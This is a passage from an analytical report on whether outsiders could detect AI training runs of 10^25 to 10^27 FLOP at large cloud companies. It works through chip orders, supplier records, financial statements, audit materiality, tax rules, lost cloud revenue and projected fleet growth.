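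Outsiders could not detect the displacement from market prices either. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 0.2% of the 16 million H100e that were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP uses 2%. The effect of either run on prices would be undetectable in a year when prices rose by 30% for other reasons.

Shortage does increase scrutiny inside the company. GPUs were already the scarcest hardware at Meta when it described its planning system, and its leaders compared the likely return on competing requests. A laboratory that asked for another 325,000 H100e would have to explain what it wanted them for. The objection is therefore right about a run of 10^27 FLOP that exceeds the laboratory's allocation, but much less convincing for a run of 10^26 FLOP within it. (The value of the displaced work in dollars is a separate matter, which the published accounts may or may not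 reflect.)

### When a run needs an order

A run on chips that the company already owns needs no purchase. The company has to order more only if the laboratory can't free enough chips and too few are already on their way:

extra order = chips for the run − chips the laboratory can free − its share of chips arriving in time

The next table compares each run with the average number of chips a company added per quarter in 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are based on Epoch AI's estimates of their fleets at the start and end of the year. The figures for Microsoft and Amazon assume that their fleets tripled during the year, as the world total did.

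| Company | Average quarterly addition, H100e | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 905,000 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 583,000 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 56% |
| Amazon | 417,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Meta | 372,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 87% |

Normal chip deliveries are more than enough for the two smaller runs. Even at Meta, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about as many chips as arrive in eight days. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs most of a quarter's deliveries at Meta or Amazon, but might still fit.

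Suppose Meta's lab wants to begin such a run and can free 200,000 of its 1 million H100e by stopping experiments. It would need 125,000 more. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of Meta's additions in 2025 to the lab, which would be 186,000 H100e in an average quarter. The lab could therefore start the run after one quarter's deliveries, without an extra order.

The result changes if the run may use only new chips and has to start within that quarter. The laboratory then has only 186,000 of the 325,000 H100e it needs, so Meta must find another 139,000, or about 55,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. Meta could take these from its recommenders' share of the deliveries or order them from Nvidia. At Google, the same run would probably fit into DeepMind's share of one quarter's deliveries, which is about 416,000 H100e if DeepMind gets 46%.

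Reported orders have been larger than any of these amounts. Google's 2024 order for 400,000 GB200s was worth about $15 billion, or $37,500 per chip. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. At the same price per chip, the 13,000 Grace Blackwells for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $0.5 billion. The 130,000 for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $4.9 billion, roughly half the value of a $10 billion order.

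A company can also rent the extra chips. In early 2026, only two customers accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's quarterly revenue of $2 billion. Meta could therefore have paid CoreWeave up to $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, without being listed as a large customer in its report. At about $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would rent 68,000 H100e, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

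Contracts large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP tend to become public. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, worth $14.2 billion through 2031, would cover about 200,000 H100e at the price above. Press reports give the size of such deals, but the tenant can use the chips for anything from training to answering users.

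### Could analysts notice the order?

An analyst would have to separate a run's chips from all the others that a hyperscaler buys, and estimates of those purchases differ widely. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta may have bought fewer than planned, or Omdia may have missed some, but the gap of 116,000 chips is more than three times the number a run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

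Analysts' estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's sales are just as imprecise. Bloomberg's analysts put Alphabet at 7% of Nvidia's total revenue in August 2024 and at 5.6% five months later.

Nvidia sold roughly 8 million H100e in 2025, if it shipped nearly three times as much computing power as in 2024, so one percentage point of its sales is about 80,000 H100e. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use chips equal to 0.4 points, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 4 points. For comparison, Epoch AI's two estimates of Microsoft's share, 21% and 18%, differ by 3 points.

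| Source of uncertainty | H100e | Runs of 10^26 FLOP | Runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hopper purchases in 2024, plan and estimate | 116,000 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales, two methods | 240,000 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Google's fleet at the end of 2025, width of the 90% range | 1,600,000 | 49 | 5 |

A sudden purchase would be easier to spot than a gradual one. Nvidia sold about 3 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. An extra order for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have been 1% of that, and one for a run of 10^27 FLOP would have been 11%. Nvidia said only that hyperscalers made up "slightly over 50%" of its data center revenue that quarter. With wording that vague, a shift of one percentage point could easily go unnoticed. Analysts would have noticed a shift of 11 points, but they would still have had to work out which customer caused it.

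By late 2026, even the larger order would have stood out less. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in its third fiscal quarter, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers (Tunguz 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). At the price of Google's 2024 order, chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would equal 0.8% of the hyperscalers' spending that quarter, and chips for a 10^27 FLOP run would equal 8%. Other customers' share of revenue fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the same quarter, an ordinary fluctuation worth about $1.3 billion, or more than twice the cost of the smaller order.

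So a run would force a visible order only if it were close to 10^27 FLOP, used new chips, and started before normal deliveries could supply them. The developer might also want a purpose-built cluster at one site. OpenAI's cluster of more than 100,000 Grace Blackwells for GPT-6 Astra came close to that description, and the public learned its size from Nvidia's CEO.

### Chips whose owner nobody has identified

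An outsider with perfect figures for the four hyperscalers would still face a large number of unattributed chips. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million accelerators to a particular company, and Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners. Their totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100 equivalents, so the numbers probably measure computing power rather than physical chips.

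The group of 3.36 million chips could supply about 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or ten of 10^27 FLOP. But many of these chips belong to known smaller companies whose individual holdings Epoch AI hasn't estimated. Koopmanschap and Barten think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If one developer could bring together 300,000 such chips, it would have enough for nine runs of 10^26 FLOP and almost enough for one of 10^27 FLOP.

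Chips that belong to hundreds of universities, startups and small clouds can't easily train one model. They matter for hyperscalers mainly because a hyperscaler can rent chips from smaller clouds, as Microsoft does. A training run for one of Microsoft's customers could therefore use chips that no estimate of Microsoft's fleet includes.

The five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power that others own also grew, but more slowly. Epoch AI's totals leave out export-controlled chips smuggled into China and unsold chips that Nvidia and other suppliers hold.

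### What suppliers can see

Suppliers know their own shipments, though Nvidia can be less certain where the chips it sells through server makers end up. It also knows something about the companies that rent its chips from its customers. Nvidia stated in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia had evidently worked out how much of its customers' demand came from a single tenant.

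A supplier's knowledge of a tenant's demand covers a whole year and includes compute for serving users, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's use. The supplier might learn more about a particular run if the buyer asked for help with a very large cluster or announced its purpose, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. If the run used chips delivered a year earlier, the supplier would receive no new order and might have no reason to ask.

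AI chip production is concentrated in few enough companies that it could be counted. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory they need. An inspector with access to these companies' production records and Nvidia's shipping records could count a hyperscaler's chips much more precisely than Epoch AI can. The inspector would still need the job records of the hyperscaler or its tenant to learn that 32,500 of those chips had spent three months training one model.

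## Check whether the run would show in published accounts

At $2 per H100-hour, the 70 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run cost $140 million. A 10^25 FLOP run costs $14 million, and a 10^27 FLOP run costs $1.4 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $560 million a day, which would cover the 10^26 FLOP run in six hours and the 10^27 FLOP run in two and a half days.

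### The price of a run

Rental prices vary with the length of the contract and the size of the customer, so the table uses four: $1.34, $2, $2.60 and $4 per H100e-hour. The $1.34 price is the one used earlier for CoreWeave's contracts. The $2.60 price is the $2 price plus 30%, because GPU prices rose by about that much in the first months of 2026. The $4 price is an assumption for a customer who rents from a large cloud without a long commitment.

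| Size of run | Chip-hours | At $1.34 | At $2 | At $2.60 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $9 million | $14 million | $18 million | $28 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $94 million | $140 million | $182 million | $280 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | $940 million | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion |

These prices are for a run that is all pretraining. If reinforcement learning is half of the FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes nearly twice as many chip-hours and costs about $270 million at $2 per chip-hour. Salaries, data and earlier experiments are additional costs.

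A company that owns its chips pays no rent. Its cost is the wear on the equipment, which accountants call depreciation, plus electricity:

cost per chip-hour = purchase price / hours of service life + kilowatts × price per kilowatt-hour

An H100 costs about $28,000. If its share of the server and network costs another $12,000, and the company writes off the total over six years, or 52,560 hours, depreciation is $0.76 an hour. The chip, its share of the server and their cooling draw about 1.76 kilowatts, which adds $0.14 an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner's cost, excluding buildings and staff, is therefore about $0.90 an hour, less than half the $2 rental price.

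At that rate, a run costs the owner $6.3 million, $63 million or $630 million, depending on its size. If the chips last only three years, the figures rise to $12 million, $117 million and $1.2 billion.

Google pays even less when it uses its own chips. The 14,000 TPUv7s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $170 million. Ninety days is 4% of a six-year life, so the run uses up about $7 million of their value. The same calculation for 32,500 H100s gives $37 million. Both figures leave out the rest of the server.

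Little of this cost depends on the run. A chip loses the same value in a quarter whether it trains a model, serves users or sits idle. The electricity for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $10 million, and the company would pay most of that anyway if it would otherwise have used the chips for experiments. So a run on chips the company already owns may add almost nothing to its total expenses.

### The cost beside capex and profit

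The next table compares each run's rental value, at $2 an hour, with results for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. Microsoft's operating income comes from its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, and its capital expenditure comes from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report on the call with investors.

| Quarterly figure | Amount | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, capex | $45.2 billion | 0.03% | 0.31% | 3.1% |
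| Microsoft, operating income | $45.9 billion | 0.03% | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| Alphabet, capex | $51.4 billion | 0.03% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| Alphabet, operating income | $40.6 billion | 0.03% | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was much smaller, at $8.4 billion, and is a fairer figure to compare with the owner's cost. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would account for $53 million of depreciation, or 0.6%. A run of 10^27 FLOP would account for 6%. Both shares would be lower on Google's own chips.

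The full-year figures in all four companies' annual reports can be compared. The percentages in brackets show the share that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at $2 an hour. They are a tenth as large for 10^25 FLOP and ten times as large for 10^27 FLOP.

| Company | Capex | Operating income | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $91 billion (0.15%) | $129 billion (0.11%) | About $61 billion (0.23%) |
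| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $88 billion (0.16%) | $129 billion (0.11%) | $32 billion (0.43%) |
| Amazon, 2025 | About $131 billion (0.11%) | $80 billion (0.18%) | Over $100 billion (under 0.14%) |
| Meta, 2025 | $72 billion (0.19%) | $83 billion (0.17%) | About $57 billion (0.25%) |

Amazon reports research only as part of "technology and infrastructure", which also covers much of the cost of running its data centers. Capex at Microsoft and Alphabet has grown so much since these reports that a run in late 2026 would be a considerably smaller share of it.

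A run that cost 3% of a quarter's capex would be hard to notice, because investors can't predict the other 97% closely. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that analysts had expected Microsoft to spend $50.7 billion in the quarter. It spent $45.2 billion, including finance leases. The $5.5 billion difference would cover 39 runs of 10^26 FLOP or nearly four of 10^27 FLOP. Capex also depends on which of Microsoft's measures is used. Its cash payments for property and equipment were $39.4 billion, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026), which is $5.8 billion less than the total with finance leases. Microsoft attributed the faster growth of its cash payments to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of leases.

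Alphabet's forecasts are no more precise. Rijo calculates that the company had to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026, a range of $10 billion with three months of the year left.

Buying new chips for the run would cost more, about $0.5 billion for 10^26 FLOP or $4.9 billion for 10^27 FLOP at 2024 prices. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that about three-quarters of the quarter's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. That is $34 billion, and the chips for a 10^27 FLOP run would be 14% of it. A purchase that size might show up as a jump in short-lived spending, but the short-lived share of capex had just risen anyway, from about 66% in the preceding three quarters to 75%. On capex of $45.2 billion, that increase is about $4 billion, nearly as much as the chips for the 10^27 FLOP run.

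### Where the cost sits

When a company buys a chip, it records the chip as an asset within a total for servers and other equipment, then expenses part of the price each quarter. Under US accounting rules, equipment with other possible uses stays on the balance sheet even while a research team is using it, and the depreciation for that period counts as research expense. AI chips fit this description well because they can go back to serving users the day a training run ends.

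The expense category therefore depends on who uses the chip. When the chip serves customers, its depreciation and power belong in the cost of revenue, and Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists the depreciation of technical infrastructure there. When a laboratory uses the chip to train a new model, they belong in research and development. If a chip does both in the same quarter, the company has to split the cost, usually based on internal records of use, and the published accounts show only the totals.

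Companies must also publish results for their main divisions, called segments, but these reveal little more. In October 2026, Microsoft went from three segments to two. The larger, Agents and Infra, includes the Azure cloud, Microsoft 365 and server software. For the quarter, it had revenue of $76.8 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion, so its expenses were $36.2 billion. Valued at rental prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be 0.4% of those expenses, and one of 10^27 FLOP would be 3.9%.

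Alphabet probably publishes the narrowest useful figure, because it reports shared AI research separately from its business segments, in a category that cost $16.8 billion in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have been 0.8% of this, and a run of 10^27 FLOP 8%. At the owner's cost of $0.90, the larger run would have been just under 4%. An analyst who saw the category grow by that much would more likely attribute the increase to new staff, higher pay or more experiments than to one particular run.

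Even much larger items can go unexplained. Alphabet's inventory rose by $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion. That increase is about eight times the rental value of a run of 10^27 FLOP. Rijo points out that Alphabet did not explain it in the earnings release, although Google has begun selling complete TPU systems, which may account for much of it.

### Materiality

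US rules require a company's accounts to be correct in all material respects, but they do not require the company to list every large expense. Under the Supreme Court's test, a matter is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. As a first filter, many accountants presume that an error smaller than 5% of profit is immaterial.

For a quarter, 5% of operating income is $2.3 billion at Microsoft and $2.0 billion at Alphabet. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs less than either amount at $2 an hour but would cost more than both at $4. For a full year, 5% of operating income is $6.5 billion at Alphabet and $4 billion at Amazon, and no run in the table costs as much as either.

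The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, accepted the 5% rule as a first step in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) but warned against using it as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. A smaller misstatement can be material if it hides a change in the trend of earnings, turns a loss into a profit, allows the company to meet analysts' forecasts, affects compliance with regulations, or conceals an unlawful transaction.

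Two of these circumstances could matter for a training run. A run above a legal limit might be material whatever its cost, because of the legal consequences. Under the EU AI Act, for example, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's third-quarter revenue at $127.6 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $15 billion, more than a hundred times the rental value of a 10^26 FLOP run.

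*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $1.0 billion charge that Alphabet took for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Alphabet's quarterly report lists the charge separately, even though it is less than the rental value of a 10^27 FLOP run, because investors care about fines and the lawsuits around them.

But a fine appears in the accounts only once there is a dispute or the company expects one. Accounting rules require a company to book a loss that is probable and that it can estimate, and to disclose one that is reasonably possible. If nobody has made a claim yet, the company has to disclose the matter only if it thinks a claim is probable. A developer that had broken a compute limit and expected no one to find out would itself decide whether a claim was probable.

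The bulletin also concerns misstatements and omissions in the accounts, and an ordinary training run is neither. If the company has recorded the chips as assets and their depreciation as a research expense, the accounts are correct, and materiality gives it no reason to list the run separately. A false entry could be a problem even if it were small, because the SEC's staff warned companies not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial, and US law separately requires accurate books in reasonable detail.

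### The new rule on breaking down expenses

In November 2024, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, adopted a rule that will make research spending somewhat easier to read. *Accounting Standards Update 2024-03* requires public companies to break down the main expense lines of their income statement in a note. For lines such as cost of revenue and research and development, the note must show purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation and the amortization of intangible assets. The company describes any remaining expenses in words.

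The rule applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will publish their first breakdowns in early 2028, for 2027, unless they adopt the rule sooner. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first breakdown will cover the year to June 2028. Quarterly breakdowns start in the following financial year.

Outsiders will then see how much depreciation a company charges to research, which is the best public sign yet of how much equipment its researchers use. Suppose the figure for one company is $10 billion a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, with $53 million of depreciation, would be 0.5% of that, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would be 5%. Even the larger run would be hard to pick out, because the line will combine all research equipment and buildings, and will change whenever the company adds chips or revises how long it expects them to last. Electricity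 will probably fall into the remainder, which the company only has to describe.

The rule will help estimate a laboratory's total computing power, but the new table won't list individual training runs either.

### When a customer pays for the run

A run by an outside developer appears differently in the accounts because the developer pays the cloud company, which records the payment as revenue while the developer records it as an expense. At $2 per chip-hour, the payment for a run of 10^27 FLOP would equal 1.5% of Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter. That is far below the 10% at which US rules require a company to disclose that it depends on a single customer. A smaller cloud company, or one that is about to go public, has more reason to describe the contract.

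SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, reported in its prospectus that year that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, one month's payment buys 625 million chip-hours, enough for nearly nine runs of 10^26 FLOP or most of one run of 10^27 FLOP. The prospectus does not specify what the chips computed.

A securities filing made Anthropic's side of such contracts public in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 6,400 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

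A training run would have a larger effect on the developer's accounts than on its cloud provider's. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million, or a quarter of that loss. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost two and a half times the loss. An expense of that size is clearly material to Anthropic's results, and the company did tell investors about the contracts behind its costs. But investors need to know what Anthropic owes and whether it can pay, and how it uses each chip-hour has little bearing on that.

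Alphabet's filing gives similar detail for a company that rents out computing capacity. It lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It also lists $130.5 billion for data center and energy leases that have not yet started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Its $567.7 billion backlog of signed business includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Microsoft's comparable backlog from commercial customers was $677 billion.

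These records are more useful for ruling a run out. A run of 10^27 FLOP in three months costs at least $310 million a month, even at $1.34 per chip-hour. A developer that owns no chips and spends less than that on all its computing could not have done such a run without a large discount. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about $31 million a month, which every leading developer exceeds many times over. For the largest developers, the records therefore cannot rule out a run of any size considered here.

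### Auditors

Auditors can see more of a company's books than the public can, but they might not find a training run either. They examine whether the chips exist, whether the company paid for them, and whether it is writing them off over a realistic period. These questions matter because so much money is in servers, and a company that claimed chips it didn't have would be in serious trouble.

Auditors plan this work around a limit above which amounts could matter to investors. If the limit for Alphabet is 5% of its 2025 operating income, it is $6.5 billion. Auditors commonly test in detail at half to three-quarters of the limit, or $3.2 to $4.8 billion here. They often disregard errors below about a twentieth of it, or around $320 million.

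At the owner's cost, the two smaller runs come to $6.3 million and $63 million. The auditor could ignore either one even if the company had recorded it wrongly. The largest run comes to $630 million. The auditor would have an error to note only if the company recorded that run wrongly, and the error would still be well below the amount auditors use to guide detailed testing.

Auditors get closest to the run when they check how the company divides depreciation between cost of revenue and research. They may ask for data on chip use, which could include a large training job. But putting the cost on the wrong line would change gross margin, not operating income. If Microsoft moved the $530 million of depreciation for a run of 10^27 FLOP from one line to the other, its gross margin of 67.8% would change by about 0.6 percentage points, or 0.06 points for a run of 10^26 FLOP. An auditor has little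 reason to trace either amount to an individual job, and no professional duty to measure the job's FLOP.

### Tax authorities

The run mostly doesn't change the company's tax bill, so tax authorities have little reason to look into it. Since 2025, US law has again allowed companies to deduct the full price of most new equipment in the year they put it into service, so the deduction for a chip is the same whatever it computes.

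The US research tax credit depends on how the chips are used, and it treats owners and tenants differently. A company can count wages for qualifying research and, under some conditions, what it pays to use someone else's computers, but not depreciation on its own. A tenant that trains a model on rented chips may therefore count part of a $140 million bill towards the credit, and has to keep evidence of the research. A hyperscaler that trains on its own chips mainly counts its engineers' wages.

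A run also leaves a record when a company's laboratory in one country uses chips that belong to a subsidiary in another, because tax rules require a realistic price for the service. A charge of $1.4 billion could interest the tax authorities in both countries, while a charge of $14 million would be routine.

In any of these cases, the tax authority would learn that the company did research and what it cost. It would not need to know how many FLOP the run used. US law generally forbids it to publish a company's tax return, so the public would learn nothing from a successful tax audit of even the largest run.

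### Lost cloud revenue

A company that trains on chips it could have rented out gives up sales. In a year when cloud capacity is short, this is the most plausible way for an internal run to affect the published results. In Microsoft's latest quarter, Azure's revenue rose from $22.4 billion to $33.2 billion. To test the effect, the table shows what Azure's growth would have been if Microsoft had done one more run entirely within that quarter, using only chips it would otherwise have rented to customers at $2 an hour.

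| Additional internal run | Revenue lost | Azure's growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 48.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 48.1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 47.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 41.9% |

Only the largest of the three runs, at 10^27 FLOP, would make a noticeable difference. Analysts had expected $32.3 billion, or growth of about 44%, according to 财联社, and the run would have moved the result from above that forecast to below it. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion, and the same loss would have lowered that growth to about 94%.

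Investors would then ask what had gone wrong, and the company would have to respond, but it would not need to mention a training run. A shortage of computing power has held back Microsoft's AI business for years, so a shortfall in Azure's growth would look like another result of that shortage. The company could also truthfully say that more capacity had gone to internal research, which would not reveal whether the capacity went to one run or many experiments.

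The table is also close to a worst case. If the run had been spread evenly over two quarters, Azure's growth this quarter would have been 45%, still above the forecast. If the chips had come from the laboratory's own allocation, Azure would have lost no sales.

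## Project how the share changes as fleets grow

A run's share of a fleet changes with two growth rates:

share after t years = share now × (growth of run / growth of fleet)^t

Each rate is a yearly multiple, so a fleet that triples in a year has a growth rate of 3. A run of 10^26 FLOP took 0.65% of Google's fleet at the end of 2025. If the fleet triples every year and the run stays the same size, the share two years later is 0.65% × (1/3)^2 = 0.07%.

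A forecast also has to specify what kind of run it is about, and people often confuse three:

- A *fixed-FLOP run* always takes the same amount of arithmetic, so its growth rate is 1. Legal thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP refer to runs of this kind.
- A *fixed-capability run* produces a model as good as some existing one. Better methods reduce the FLOP this takes, so its growth rate is below 1.
- *The largest run of the day* is whichever run is biggest at the time. Its share rises only if the largest runs grow faster than the fleet.

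If the fleet triples every year and a run of fixed capability needs a tenth as much FLOP each year as the year before, that run's share of the fleet would fall from 0.65% to 0.0007% in two years. If the largest run also started at 0.65%, its share would rise over the same two years to 1.2% if its compute grew fourfold a year, or to 1.8% if it grew fivefold.

### How fast fleets grow

Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, used earlier, covers only the period since 2024. Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the computing power of chips sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That rate is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. The lower rate is a better basis for a forecast because it excludes that surge.

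After a surge in sales, the total number of chips grows faster than sales for a while, because new deliveries are large compared with the older stock. The capacity installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024, while the world total tripled, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will rise from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 135 million a year later and about 340 million at the end of 2028, which is slightly more than 2.5 times a year. The projections below use 2.6, the rate used earlier for 2026.

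Spending and chip prices can be used to check the sales figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023. For sales to grow 2.5 times a year, spending would therefore have to grow 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68 times, or 68% a year. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year, which is almost the same.

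Epoch AI sees some sign in the sales data that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

A single company's fleet can grow faster or slower than the world total. Google's grew 3.7 times in 2025 and Meta's 2.8 times. The five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% to 71% in seven quarters, so their combined fleet grew about 7% a year faster than the world total. At that pace, their share would reach 87% by the end of 2028. That seems unlikely, because other customers led Nvidia's growth in early 2026.

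### Whether the largest runs still grow 4 to 5 times a year

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. For several years, the chip supply grew much more slowly. Before the latest boom, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, so the largest training runs took a rising share of it.

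The record-setting training runs from GPT-4 onward suggest that the trend has not held since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the press figure discussed earlier.

| Model | Date | Total FLOP | Yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.0 times |
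| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | 1.6 times |

If the record had grown 5 times a year, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Even if Astra used 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, the high case for its chips, growth since Grok-3 was only 2.2 times a year. From GPT-4 to Astra, growth averaged 3.0 times a year, roughly the same rate as the fleets.

These rates are based on very few models. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and a developer may have finished a larger run without announcing its size. The average of 5 times a year covers the whole period since 2020, so it would change little even if growth had slowed sharply in the past two years.

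Other evidence suggests that the share dipped in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest known run in that period, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's. OpenAI's largest run therefore used a much smaller share of its computing power than before.

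*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, dates the return of larger models to late 2025. It gives Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely first examples, with sizes suited to training with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's FLOP. That range is probably too high for Opus 4.5, since Nesov later estimated under 10^26 FLOP for it, less than five times GPT-4's.

There are good reasons to expect faster growth again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an argument that the lull was temporary, partly because even the richest companies need time to build data centers. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the figures for Astra support that. If OpenAI trained a model for 90 days on Astra's 100,000 Grace Blackwells and the 400,000 still to come, the run would use 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP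 at the standard settings, about four times Astra's training compute.

Training FLOP can also grow through longer runs, which do not need more chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If a run's FLOP grow fivefold and its duration grows by a factor of 1.4, it needs 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times as many chips. Its chip share therefore rises more slowly than its chip-hour share. Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, after which further growth would have to come from more or faster chips.

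### Shares of past runs

The best documented past training run is Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 H100s. In *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, You and Owen (2024) estimated how many chips the four hyperscalers owned in mid-2024. Voronoi lists the results as 1.24 million H100 equivalents for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. Llama's run therefore used 4.1% of Meta's fleet. By the end of 2025, the same number of chips was 0.7% of the fleet.

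That fall implies that Meta's fleet grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. Some of that growth appears only because the older estimate left out AMD chips. Counting only Nvidia chips at both dates gives a factor of 2.8 a year.

For a while, the number of chips in Meta's largest run grew about as fast as its fleet. Behemoth's 32,000 GPUs were 5.3% of the Nvidia chips Meta owned at the end of 2024, slightly more than Llama's share. But while Behemoth was still in training, Epoch AI estimated its total compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times Llama's. Its chip share was higher mainly because Meta used twice as many chips at once.

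At the standard settings, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken a much larger share of each fleet in mid-2024: 2.6% of Google's, 4.9% of Microsoft's, 8% of Meta's and 11% of Amazon's. These shares are less reliable than the newer ones because the estimate behind them compared chips by 16-bit speed and, as Epoch AI explains, covered only Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, so it missed Amazon's Trainium.

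Epoch AI's data support only a rough estimate of GPT-4's share of Microsoft's fleet in 2022. Its ownership data are weak before 2023, and its sales data for Nvidia begin only in early 2022. At the standard settings, GPT-4 would have needed about 21,700 A100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 589,000 A100s from about February to September 2022. If Microsoft bought a fifth of them, GPT-4 used 18% of those purchases. Microsoft also owned A100s from 2020 and 2021, so the share of its whole fleet was probably lower, perhaps around 10%.

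Even 10% would be more than GPT-6 Astra's share, which was at most 7% of the fleet Microsoft had at the end of 2025. Yet Astra used nearly 50 times as many FLOP.

### When better methods reduce the FLOP

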